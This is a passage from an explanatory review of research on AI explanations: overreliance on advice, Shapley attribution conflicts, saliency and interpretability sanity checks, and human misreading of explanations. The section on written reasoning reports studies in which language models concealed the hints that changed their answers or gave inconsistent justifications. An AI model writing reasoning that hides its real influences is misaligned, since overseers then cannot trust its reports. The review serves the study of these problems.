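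Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than evaluators without it, particularly when it recommended rejection. That difference mainly reflects the advice rather than the rationales. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve the quality of decisions. There were also signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential, which Lane and colleagues describe as concerning rather than conclusive.

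A later version of the paper, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), apparently found that AI recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales. In the 2025 version, both kinds of support had outperformed unaided screening. Wright also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, meaning proposals that evaluators rejected but an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers attribute this to evaluators relying on persuasive text instead of verifying independently.

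According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the research, evaluators agreed with about 75% of the AI's recommendations whether or not they saw rationales. Those who never saw the recommendations made the same choice 54% of the time. If these second-hand figures are right, rationales mostly changed which advice people followed, not how often they followed it. Evaluators who saw rationales let through fewer weak proposals but rejected more of the promising ones.

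How much this matters depends on what happens after the screening. A weak proposal that gets through will face further review, but a rejected one may never be reconsidered. Similarly, when a loan officer turns down a sound applicant, the bank never finds out that she would have repaid. What counted as a mistake in this experiment is also somewhat uncertain, because the benchmark was the judgement of four experts and nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

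### Biased advice in hospitals

Critics of explanations often cite a study of hospital clinicians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points among 457 clinicians, and that the explanations failed to help them recognise the bias. The drop is measured against the same clinicians working unaided, so it combines the harm from the biased advice with any effect of the explanations, and does not show that the explanations caused it.

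The original trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), included the missing comparison. Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Some of the AI advice was deliberately biased, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were images highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

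| Advice | Change in accuracy from an unaided baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

Biased advice did slightly more damage without explanations than with them. The difference was 2.3 points in favour of explanations (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a small harm or a moderate benefit from them. It shows that explanations were a poor defence against biased advice, but not that they made clinicians follow more of it.

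That finding is still serious for a hospital that plans to rely on explanations as a safeguard. If managers believe clinicians will spot a biased model from its explanations, they may test the model less thoroughly before deploying it. The harm would then come from the managers' false sense of security rather than from how clinicians read the images.

### How large is the average effect?

Chance could have affected the results of each of the car-pricing, prediction and hospital experiments, so it helps to look at many studies together. The AI-only comparison in Haag's meta-analysis covers 7,706 participants and draws on a set of 27 articles. The small average gain of 0.09 standard deviations comes from this comparison. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this would be a gain of about 1.4 points.

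The average stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 when Haag removed each study in turn. About half of the variation between individual results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error (an I² of 50%). When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, I² fell to 15% and the average barely changed, at 0.10. These figures are evidence against the idea that explanations usually make decisions much worse, but they also suggest that a few settings differ sharply from the rest.

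Weaknesses in the studies make the small gain less certain. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 studies, moderate ("some concerns") in 12 and high in four, and the reported gains rose with the risk. Typical problems were that researchers didn't report how they had assigned people to groups, or removed participants from the analysis. For example, if researchers remove people who seemed inattentive, and more of them come from one group, the groups are no longer comparable. Without the four high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero.

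This pattern means that the strongest evidence for a benefit is also the least reliable. It doesn't prove that poor methods produced the gains, because there are only four studies and their tasks may have suited explanations better. Using a standard statistical test, Haag found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results.

Haag's meta-analysis measured only how often people were right overall, so it can't show whether explanations helped people recognise good advice or simply made them agree with the AI more often. Most studies also gave too little information, or varied too little, for Haag to test whether the AI's own accuracy made a difference, though there is reason to expect that it would.

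### What an average can hide

In a choice between two options, a person is right if she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Let *p* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct. When explanations change how often people follow each kind of advice, the effect on their accuracy is:

change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in following wrong advice)

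Suppose explanations make officers follow correct advice 3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12 points more often. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends entirely on how good the AI is:

| Share of AI advice that is correct | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | +1.5 points |
| 80% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 0 |
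| 60% | 1.8 points | 4.8 points | −3.0 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points | −4.5 points |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, a researcher who measured only accuracy would report that explanations had no effect, even though officers had become much more likely to accept a bad recommendation. This happened with the imaginary officers, who made 70 correct decisions with or without explanations. The same change in behaviour would look like a success if the AI were right 90% of the time.

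The formula also shows that accuracy can improve without anyone becoming better at judging advice. If people become 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by 6 points with an AI that is correct 80% of the time. Any such increase improves accuracy as long as the AI is right more than half the time. The small average gain in Haag's meta-analysis is therefore compatible with explanations that only make people more likely to follow any advice. To test whether people judge advice better, researchers have to compare how often they follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. An explanation that helps people tell the two apart should widen the difference between these rates.

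Marusich and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not change significantly is therefore weak evidence about whether people became worse at spotting errors. Their AI was right about 70% of the time. If explanations had raised reliance by 5 points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy should have risen by about 2 points, which an experiment of that size could miss. The separate rates for right and wrong predictions are more informative, even though that analysis was exploratory.

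Experimenters often choose an AI accuracy that suits their purpose, as Matschak and colleagues did when they set theirs at 50%. This produces plenty of bad advice to study, but the effect on total accuracy may not carry over to a real system. A bank's model may be right 90% of the time in ordinary years and much less often in a recession, when borrowers no longer behave like those in the training data. Explanations that seemed harmless in the bank's pilot could then cost it money. The calculation is only approximate here, because loan officers might notice the extra errors and follow less advice. They would notice late, though, since a default can take years.

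Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A bank that lends to someone who defaults may lose most of the loan, while a bank that refuses a customer who would have repaid loses only the interest. For the customer, being wrongly refused is the worse mistake. The MIT Solve experiment suggests that explanations can replace one kind of error with another, so different people can end up worse off even when the number of mistakes stays the same.

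There is still a reasonable case for explanations. If a system is right 95% of the time and people reject too much of its advice, more compliance will prevent more mistakes than it causes. A bank might accept a rise in overreliance for that reason. If it does, it should test whether a plain statement of the model's track record would increase compliance as much, and it shouldn't also count on its officers to catch the model's errors in the other 5% of cases.

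### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to reduce overreliance by making people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision first, wait before the advice appeared, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

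People with a high "need for cognition", which Harvard's engineering school describes as enjoying and being motivated by analytical thinking, benefited more from the design than others did. The design may therefore help least the officers who are most inclined to accept whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

Marusich and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that compared ways to improve people's reliance on language models. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the model appropriately. Other designs reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. If a bank's officers spent an extra minute on each of 30,000 applications, that would take 500 hours, which the bank could instead use to have a second person examine the most doubtful files.

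Recording a first judgement may not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record one before they see an explanation, but participants in their experiment did so for every car and still abandoned correct answers about once per person. They gave their first judgement with a click and had no reason to defend it. Writing down a reason might work better but would take longer.

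Matschak and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify changing their minds after an explanation. A reminder is easy to add, but people may soon stop noticing it. Requiring a justification would make helpful switches harder as well as harmful ones, and their participants made few helpful switches to begin with.

Any design that makes advice harder to accept can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, because people reject some right advice along with the wrong. Suppose a forcing function makes people follow wrong advice 10 percentage points less often and right advice 3 points less often. If the AI is correct 60% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 2.2 points. If it is correct 80% of the time, their accuracy falls by 0.4 points, because there is more right advice to reject.

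Giving people arguments both for and against the AI's answer might avoid this trade-off, because it gives them something to weigh and doesn't simply slow them down. Biswas and colleagues tested this alongside written reasoning and post hoc explanations, and it was the only condition that helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. However, people have to read two arguments, one of which will usually support the wrong answer. A language model may also write the weaker case so well that people reject good advice.

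Banks could reserve the slower procedures for applications where the model has often been wrong, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse. To do that, a bank has to know where its model fails, and it can't learn this from loan repayments alone because the applicants it refused never had a chance to repay.

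## When the explanation misdescribes the model

A correct recommendation can come with an unfaithful explanation. For example, a model may recommend approving a loan because of the applicant's repayment history, while the explanation cites her steady job. A loan officer who follows the recommendation makes no mistake on this loan, but may then give steady jobs too much weight in other cases. A developer who reads the same explanation may spend a week on a part of the model that had no influence on the recommendation.

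Explanations can also be unstable, changing a lot when the model and the case have hardly changed. LIME makes its altered copies of an application at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different lists. Two methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. These faults don't always occur together. Software that attributed every refusal to the applicant's age would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. An explanation may also change sharply for a good reason, because a small change in the input can sharply change the model's output. Running the same method twice on exactly the same case is therefore a better test of stability.

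### One model, two Shapley answers

SHAP substitutes ordinary values for a case's own, and the two ways of choosing them can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model receives two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1 and both average 0, so the average output is 0. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1 higher than average. The Shapley calculation has to divide this difference between the two features.

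To do so, it needs the expected output for each set of known features. The two methods differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not. The interventional method sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from the whole dataset, as if the two were unrelated. The output equals x1, so its average is 0. The conditional method, also called observational, uses only cases where x2 is 1. In those cases x1 is also 1, so the expected output is 1.

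| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, the Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

- Interventional, x1: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1
- Interventional, x2: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0
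- Conditional, x1: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
- Conditional, x2: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x2 would correctly conclude from the interventional scores that it does not. From the conditional scores, she would wrongly conclude that x2 matters as much as x1, even though changing x2 alone does not change the output. The conditional calculation is still correct, because it measures how well x2 predicts the output, and x2 predicts it perfectly. The auditor might well want to know that too if x1 were an applicant's neighbourhood and x2 the applicant's ethnicity.

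*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a version of this example in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the conditional method gives half of that, 0.25, to the unused feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) relaxes the example so that x2 matches x1 only with probability *p*. The unused feature's credit is then ½ × (*p* − ½), which is 0.2 if the features match 90% of the time and zero if they match half the time. Most features in real data are somewhat correlated, so an auditor should expect many such small scores.

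Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional method. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they represent are related in the outside world, so the way to measure an input's influence is to change only that input. They add that SHAP's creators had justified it with the conditional method and used the interventional one only as an approximation. On this view, other researchers made SHAP worse when they tried to improve the approximation.

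But the interventional method has to run the model on cases that cannot exist, such as x1 = −1 with x2 = 1. Suppose a second model computes 11 × x1 − 10 × x2. The two features are equal in every real case, so its output is again x1. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, so x1 now scores 11 and x2 scores −10. The auditor would correctly conclude that this model uses x2. She might also conclude that x2 counts heavily against people, although the two models' outputs match for every real person. The conditional method gives each feature 0.5 in both models, so its scores don't distinguish them.

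*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies a serious difficulty with each of two methods for computing Shapley values. The conditional method needs an additional model of how the features are related, and the interventional method relies on how the model being explained behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, respond that each method is right for some purposes. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional method still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues say this could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers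 left out, but that a simple correlation analysis could do the same. Fairness research still uses the distinction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares results from both methods.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on loan data. They set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This result is unsurprising because their model was linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's interventional score is how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

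The conditional method did better on cancer data. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model to predict it, and ranked the genes by each method's scores. More of the 40 showed up in the conditional ranking. A model may rely on one gene and ignore a correlated one that is the real cause, and a biologist looking for causes wants to see both. Conditional scores would mislead the auditor, but they help the biologist, who might overlook a gene by using the interventional scores the auditor needs.

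### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Conflicts like this are common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post hoc methods on four real datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners the researchers interviewed, 84% had come across such conflicts in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. (A company could also choose whichever explanation suits it best.)

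Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent feature, what the case is compared with, and how much an altered copy may differ from the original. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. In their view, it is usually pointless to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which properties one wants.

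The Shapley example supports this only up to a point. If the auditor is asking whether the model uses x2, one of the two scores is right and the other is misleading. But the screen shows a score but not the question it answers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers state their assumptions. That would help the auditor but do little for a refused applicant, who is unlikely to know what a reference distribution is.

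Some apparent conflicts are sampling noise. Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every combination of features, so software usually samples some of them. When Chen and colleagues repeated their conditional estimates 20 times, the estimates took longer to settle when the features were more strongly correlated. Two analysts could therefore use the same method on the same loan and get different rankings because one stopped sampling too early. More sampling would fix this, but it would not reconcile the interventional and conditional scores.

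### Testing saliency maps with random weights

Researchers and developers also use explanations, and the errors they miss can affect everyone who uses their systems. People who build image classifiers often rely on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph looks convincing, even if the method simply outlines whatever is in the picture.

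In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, working layer by layer from the output back towards the image and redrawing the map at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

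Some maps changed when the network's upper layers were randomized, including those based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output would move if a pixel changed slightly. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a trained model. A developer who used such a map to check that a network was relying on the dog and not the grass could have been reassured by a picture that would have looked much the same for a broken network.

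Other researchers have since questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the results were due to the choice of image tasks rather than the maps. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily score high on the test. They also found that strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. The test is best used as a warning about maps that barely change, since a map that changes a great deal may still be wrong about what the network uses.

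### Convincing structure inside language models

The same problem has reappeared with newer tools for studying the internals of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language". They can then score the label by testing whether it predicts which other texts activate the feature.

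In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models that had random weights and had never been trained on text. The features scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because a random network still passes on patterns in its input, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label. Trained models may well contain more complex features, but a good score can't show that the model learned a feature, let alone that it uses it.

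Experiments that change a model's internal activity can also mislead, even though they seem to offer stronger evidence. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If copying a pattern makes the model complete a sentence with "John" instead of "Mary", researchers may infer that the model stores the name in that pattern. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this inference can be wrong. One component of the pattern may track the name without affecting the output, while another can affect the output but is normally inactive. Copying them together activates the second component, so the answer changes by a route the model does not normally use.

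Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to "use" a component, and further patching experiments may not settle that.

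*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general problem. Researchers often test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by looking for a translation between the algorithm's steps and the network's activity. If they allow the translation to be arbitrarily complicated, they can match practically any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues did so with language models that had random weights and could not perform the task, which means the translation was performing the computation that researchers would attribute to the model.

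A random network is therefore a useful comparison for these tools, just as a group without explanations is in experiments on people. Without that comparison, a bank's validation team might approve a credit model because its internal features have sensible labels, even though labels for an untrained model would have looked just as sensible.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

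Language models can leave out the real reason for an answer when they write their reasoning. To test this, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint very probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. An early study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that models hardly ever mentioned it and usually gave other plausible reasons for the answer.

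Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test of this kind on models trained to reason at length before answering (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). It used six kinds of hint, ranging from a user's suggestion to an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

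METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that these hints were too easy. A model can copy an answer without any written steps, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in them. When METR used hints that were hard to decode, the models almost always wrote out the decoding. This suggests that written reasoning is more reliable for complicated processes than the 25% figure implies. The finding is less reassuring for lending, because a model can mark down an applicant with a foreign-sounding name without any complicated reasoning.

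Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and supported it with different facts. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These figures can't be compared directly with the far worse ones from the hint tests, which include only cases in which a known influence changed the answer. The figures here are a share of ordinary question pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to contradict itself.

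These models are all more than a year old, so their exact rates may not apply to current models. Training that rewards or penalises a model for what its written reasoning contains can also make that reasoning less informative.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

None of these tests shows that anyone was harmed. Developers often assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better, but few experiments have varied faithfulness and measured its effect on understanding.

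Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the correctness of explanations in an experiment with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. The AI's choice depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, and the rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed which stretch the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, it covered the right stretch completely. For others, the researchers had shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

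| Share of heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

On average, people's predictions were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% faithful than with perfect ones, and they were no worse at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With perfect heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others did little better than chance, but at 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 75% right. Raising an explanation's faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may therefore help no one, at least in a task like this one.

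Baer and colleagues had no group without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show that a poor heatmap is worse than none. They designed the lines to be almost impossible to classify without help, so people with no heatmap would probably have scored close to 50% as well. For prediction, the bad heatmaps seem more useless than harmful. They could still have done harm by giving people false beliefs about the AI. In the 70% group, 37 of the 50 participants named a wrong pattern, but so did 31 of the 51 people whose heatmaps were perfect.

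### Rejecting right advice because of a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation can make people reject a right answer. *Explanations considered harmful*, a 2024 study by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, calls this the XAI halo effect, because a bad impression of the explanation spreads to the advice. In the study, 22 master's students in AI worked on 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The advice was right for 13 puzzles, seven with a good explanation and six with a misleading one that gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

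Students were significantly less accurate when right advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with one that wasn't misleading. The difference was large, but the two kinds of explanation accompanied different puzzles, which may account for some of it. Cabitza and colleagues say the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make the true effect larger. The study also had no group that received advice alone, so it can't show that misleading explanations were worse than no explanation.

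It isn't clear why the students went wrong either. Their confidence was not significantly lower with misleading explanations, which the researchers take as a sign that students did not notice the problem. But with only 22 people, the study could have missed a drop in confidence. The advice in these cases was also right, so students who made mistakes must have rejected or misunderstood it. They may have seen that the reasoning was poor and tried to do better, or the explanation may have confused them about the puzzle.

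An earlier experiment, reported in *Can You Explain That?* (2019), did include games without explanations. Players tried to find an image by asking a machine questions about it. Incorrect explanations hurt their performance, while correct ones did not improve it compared with games without explanations. The researchers suggest that incorrect explanations made players disbelieve correct answers. When most of the machine's answers were wrong, however, a few correct explanations helped players work out which answers to believe. Doubting an answer because its explanation is wrong is therefore sensible if wrong explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. It is harmful when the answer is right and only the explanation is wrong, which can happen when a separate procedure writes the explanations.

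### Learning the wrong reasons

People may also follow correct advice but learn something false from the explanation, which could hurt them later when they work without the AI. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people who had to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, and then another six alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

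GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always right. The wrong explanations described features of one of the other styles, and the researchers chose features that participants could not easily rule out by looking at the picture. An AI graded the written descriptions, and its grades agreed reasonably well with those of two human graders.

| Support during the main task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
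|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the results don't establish this. People who had seen wrong explanations were 2.1 percentage points less accurate afterwards than people who had received advice alone, which was far from a significant difference. They were also 12 points more accurate than people who had received no help, presumably because they had seen twelve correctly labelled buildings. They were significantly less accurate during the main task than people who saw correct explanations, but the 9-point gap afterwards was not significant.

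Spitzer and colleagues also cite the drop in accuracy after support was removed. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points after wrong explanations, but by almost as much, 22.5 points, after advice alone. It also fell by 9.6 points in the group that never had support, so part of the drop has nothing to do with AI.

The clearest sign of harm is in the written descriptions, where people who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had received only advice. The difference was still significant after a correction for multiple tests, but only just (p = 0.046). So the wrong explanations seem to have damaged people's understanding of the styles more than their ability to recognise them. Oddly, people who had received only advice described the styles best, slightly ahead of those who had seen correct explanations.

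The experiment may have been too small to detect harm to later accuracy. With 40 people in each group, the reported figures are compatible with wrong explanations changing later accuracy by anything from a drop of about 13 points to a gain of about 9, compared with advice alone. Participants could also open an accurate description of the three styles at any time during the main task, which may have protected some of them. People who learn from an AI at work often have no such reference and may see hundreds of explanations instead of twelve.

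For a bank that trains new loan officers with AI support, the AI's explanations may matter more than its accuracy scores. A trainee who has learned the wrong reasons could still make the right decisions for months while the model works well. Her misunderstanding would show when a refused applicant asked her why, or when an unusual application arrived while the software was down.

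## When people misread an accurate explanation

A loan officer can also form a false belief from an accurate explanation of a model. Suppose her screen correctly shows that a low income added 0.15 to one applicant's risk score. She might conclude that income is the model's most important input for every applicant, or feel that she understands the model after seeing a single case. If the screen lists forty inputs, she may overlook the one that should have worried her. She may also draw a conclusion about people rather than the model, and decide that people on low incomes are bad borrowers in general.

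A more faithful explanation would not prevent any of these four errors, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a shorter list is easier to take in, but it leaves more questions unanswered, and people tend to fill the gaps themselves.

### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when they want an answer that an explanation doesn't contain. They interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. Each looked at the case of "Alex", who had requested a higher credit limit. A model had given the request a score of 31, where higher scores meant approval was more likely.

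Participants examined three standard explanations, one at a time: a list of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score would change if a single feature varied and everything else stayed the same. For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that value rose, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

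Participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer they needed, they seldom said so. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from it. Four of the nine participants used the SHAP scores to decide which way a feature should change. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and therefore needed to rise, but a negative contribution can equally come from a value that is too high, such as a large debt. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.

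The refused loan applicant shows why this last inference fails. Suppose the bank's model is linear, and that her low income added 0.15 to her risk score of 0.58 while her large loan added 0.10. If she asked for a loan of average size, her score would fall to 0.48, below the bank's threshold of 0.5. A true counterfactual could therefore mention only the loan, even though her income added more to her score.

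All nine participants also judged a feature's importance from the size or shape of its ICE curve, and assumed that one applicant's curves applied to other applicants. These inferences can be wrong even for a simple model that refuses anyone with a low income or a large loan. The income curve for an applicant with a small loan jumps at the point where the model starts to approve, but the curve for an applicant with a large loan is flat because no income would be enough.

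Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", by analogy with software that hides its workings until a user needs to know them. For example, whether a steep curve means an important feature depends on how the software produced the curve, which the screen doesn't show. An explanation can be leaky for one question and adequate for another.

They then measured how common the problem was in an online experiment with 316 people. Participants answered ten questions about an explanation and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. Among participants who saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed, those with SHAP scores answered those six correctly 28.7% of the time, and those with ICE curves 16.4%. The same SHAP group was right 67.6% of the time on the four questions that could be answered from the scores. A comprehension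 test limited to what was on the screen would have missed most of these errors.

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading explanations. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others that found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools. They also cite work by Collaris and others, in which data scientists' expectations of feature attributions did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. A bank would probably ask data scientists to check its explanations before customers saw them.

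Xuan and colleagues' participants did not have to act on their conclusions, so the study shows misunderstanding but not loss. Such misunderstanding could easily lead to loss, however. For example, an applicant who misreads a negative score may spend a year changing the wrong thing, or changing the right one in the wrong direction.

### Feeling that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to believe that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Psychologists first described it in people's understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks. In 2021, Chromik and others applied the idea to AI (in a separate paper from the one on dark patterns). According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik's team found that people generalised explanations of single cases to the whole model, and argued that simplified explanations can lead people to overestimate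 how well they understand it.

A false sense of understanding differs from a wrong conclusion, though the two often occur together. An officer who misreads a SHAP score but feels unsure may ask a colleague, while one who feels she understands the model has no reason to ask, even if she has not yet drawn any conclusion.

Dataset documentation might be especially likely to create this feeling, because it can be long and thorough on matters such as why someone collected the data, what they contain and what uses they suit, without describing how the model reaches a decision. Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, proposed using such documentation to study the harms of explanations. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, reported an experiment with 32 people on how much detail to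 include, which they had identified as a possible source of trouble when reviewing earlier work on pitfalls.

Participants assessed AI systems using either a summary or a detailed version of the documentation, both with the same core content. The researchers also varied whether participants saw all of the text from the start or opened parts of it when they wanted to, a design called progressive disclosure. Participants then rated their trust, understanding and mental effort, and took part in interviews.

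The detailed version succeeded by the usual standards. It increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and people preferred it even though it took significantly more effort. In a later paper on the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) wrote that people may have felt they understood the systems better than they did. In a setting with real decisions, this could lead them to rely on a system too much.

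That harm is an inference, because the experiment involved no consequential decisions and didn't measure overreliance. It also can't show that participants overestimated their understanding, because it had no good measure of what they actually understood. Participants listed advantages and disadvantages of each system, and the researchers judged whether these critiques were accurate. But people could draw different and equally defensible conclusions from the same documentation, so Anik and Bunt call the measure a limited proxy. People who read more about a dataset may well have understood the system better.

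*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) gives more direct evidence that people can learn something true about a system and still become worse at predicting what it will do. It compared two versions of a prototype that explained an AI agent's moves. People who used the explanations more scored higher on their understanding of the concepts behind the agent's behaviour. But the improved explanations, one of which listed the agent's top five moves, sometimes hurt people's predictions of its next move, apparently because people followed the explanations too closely.

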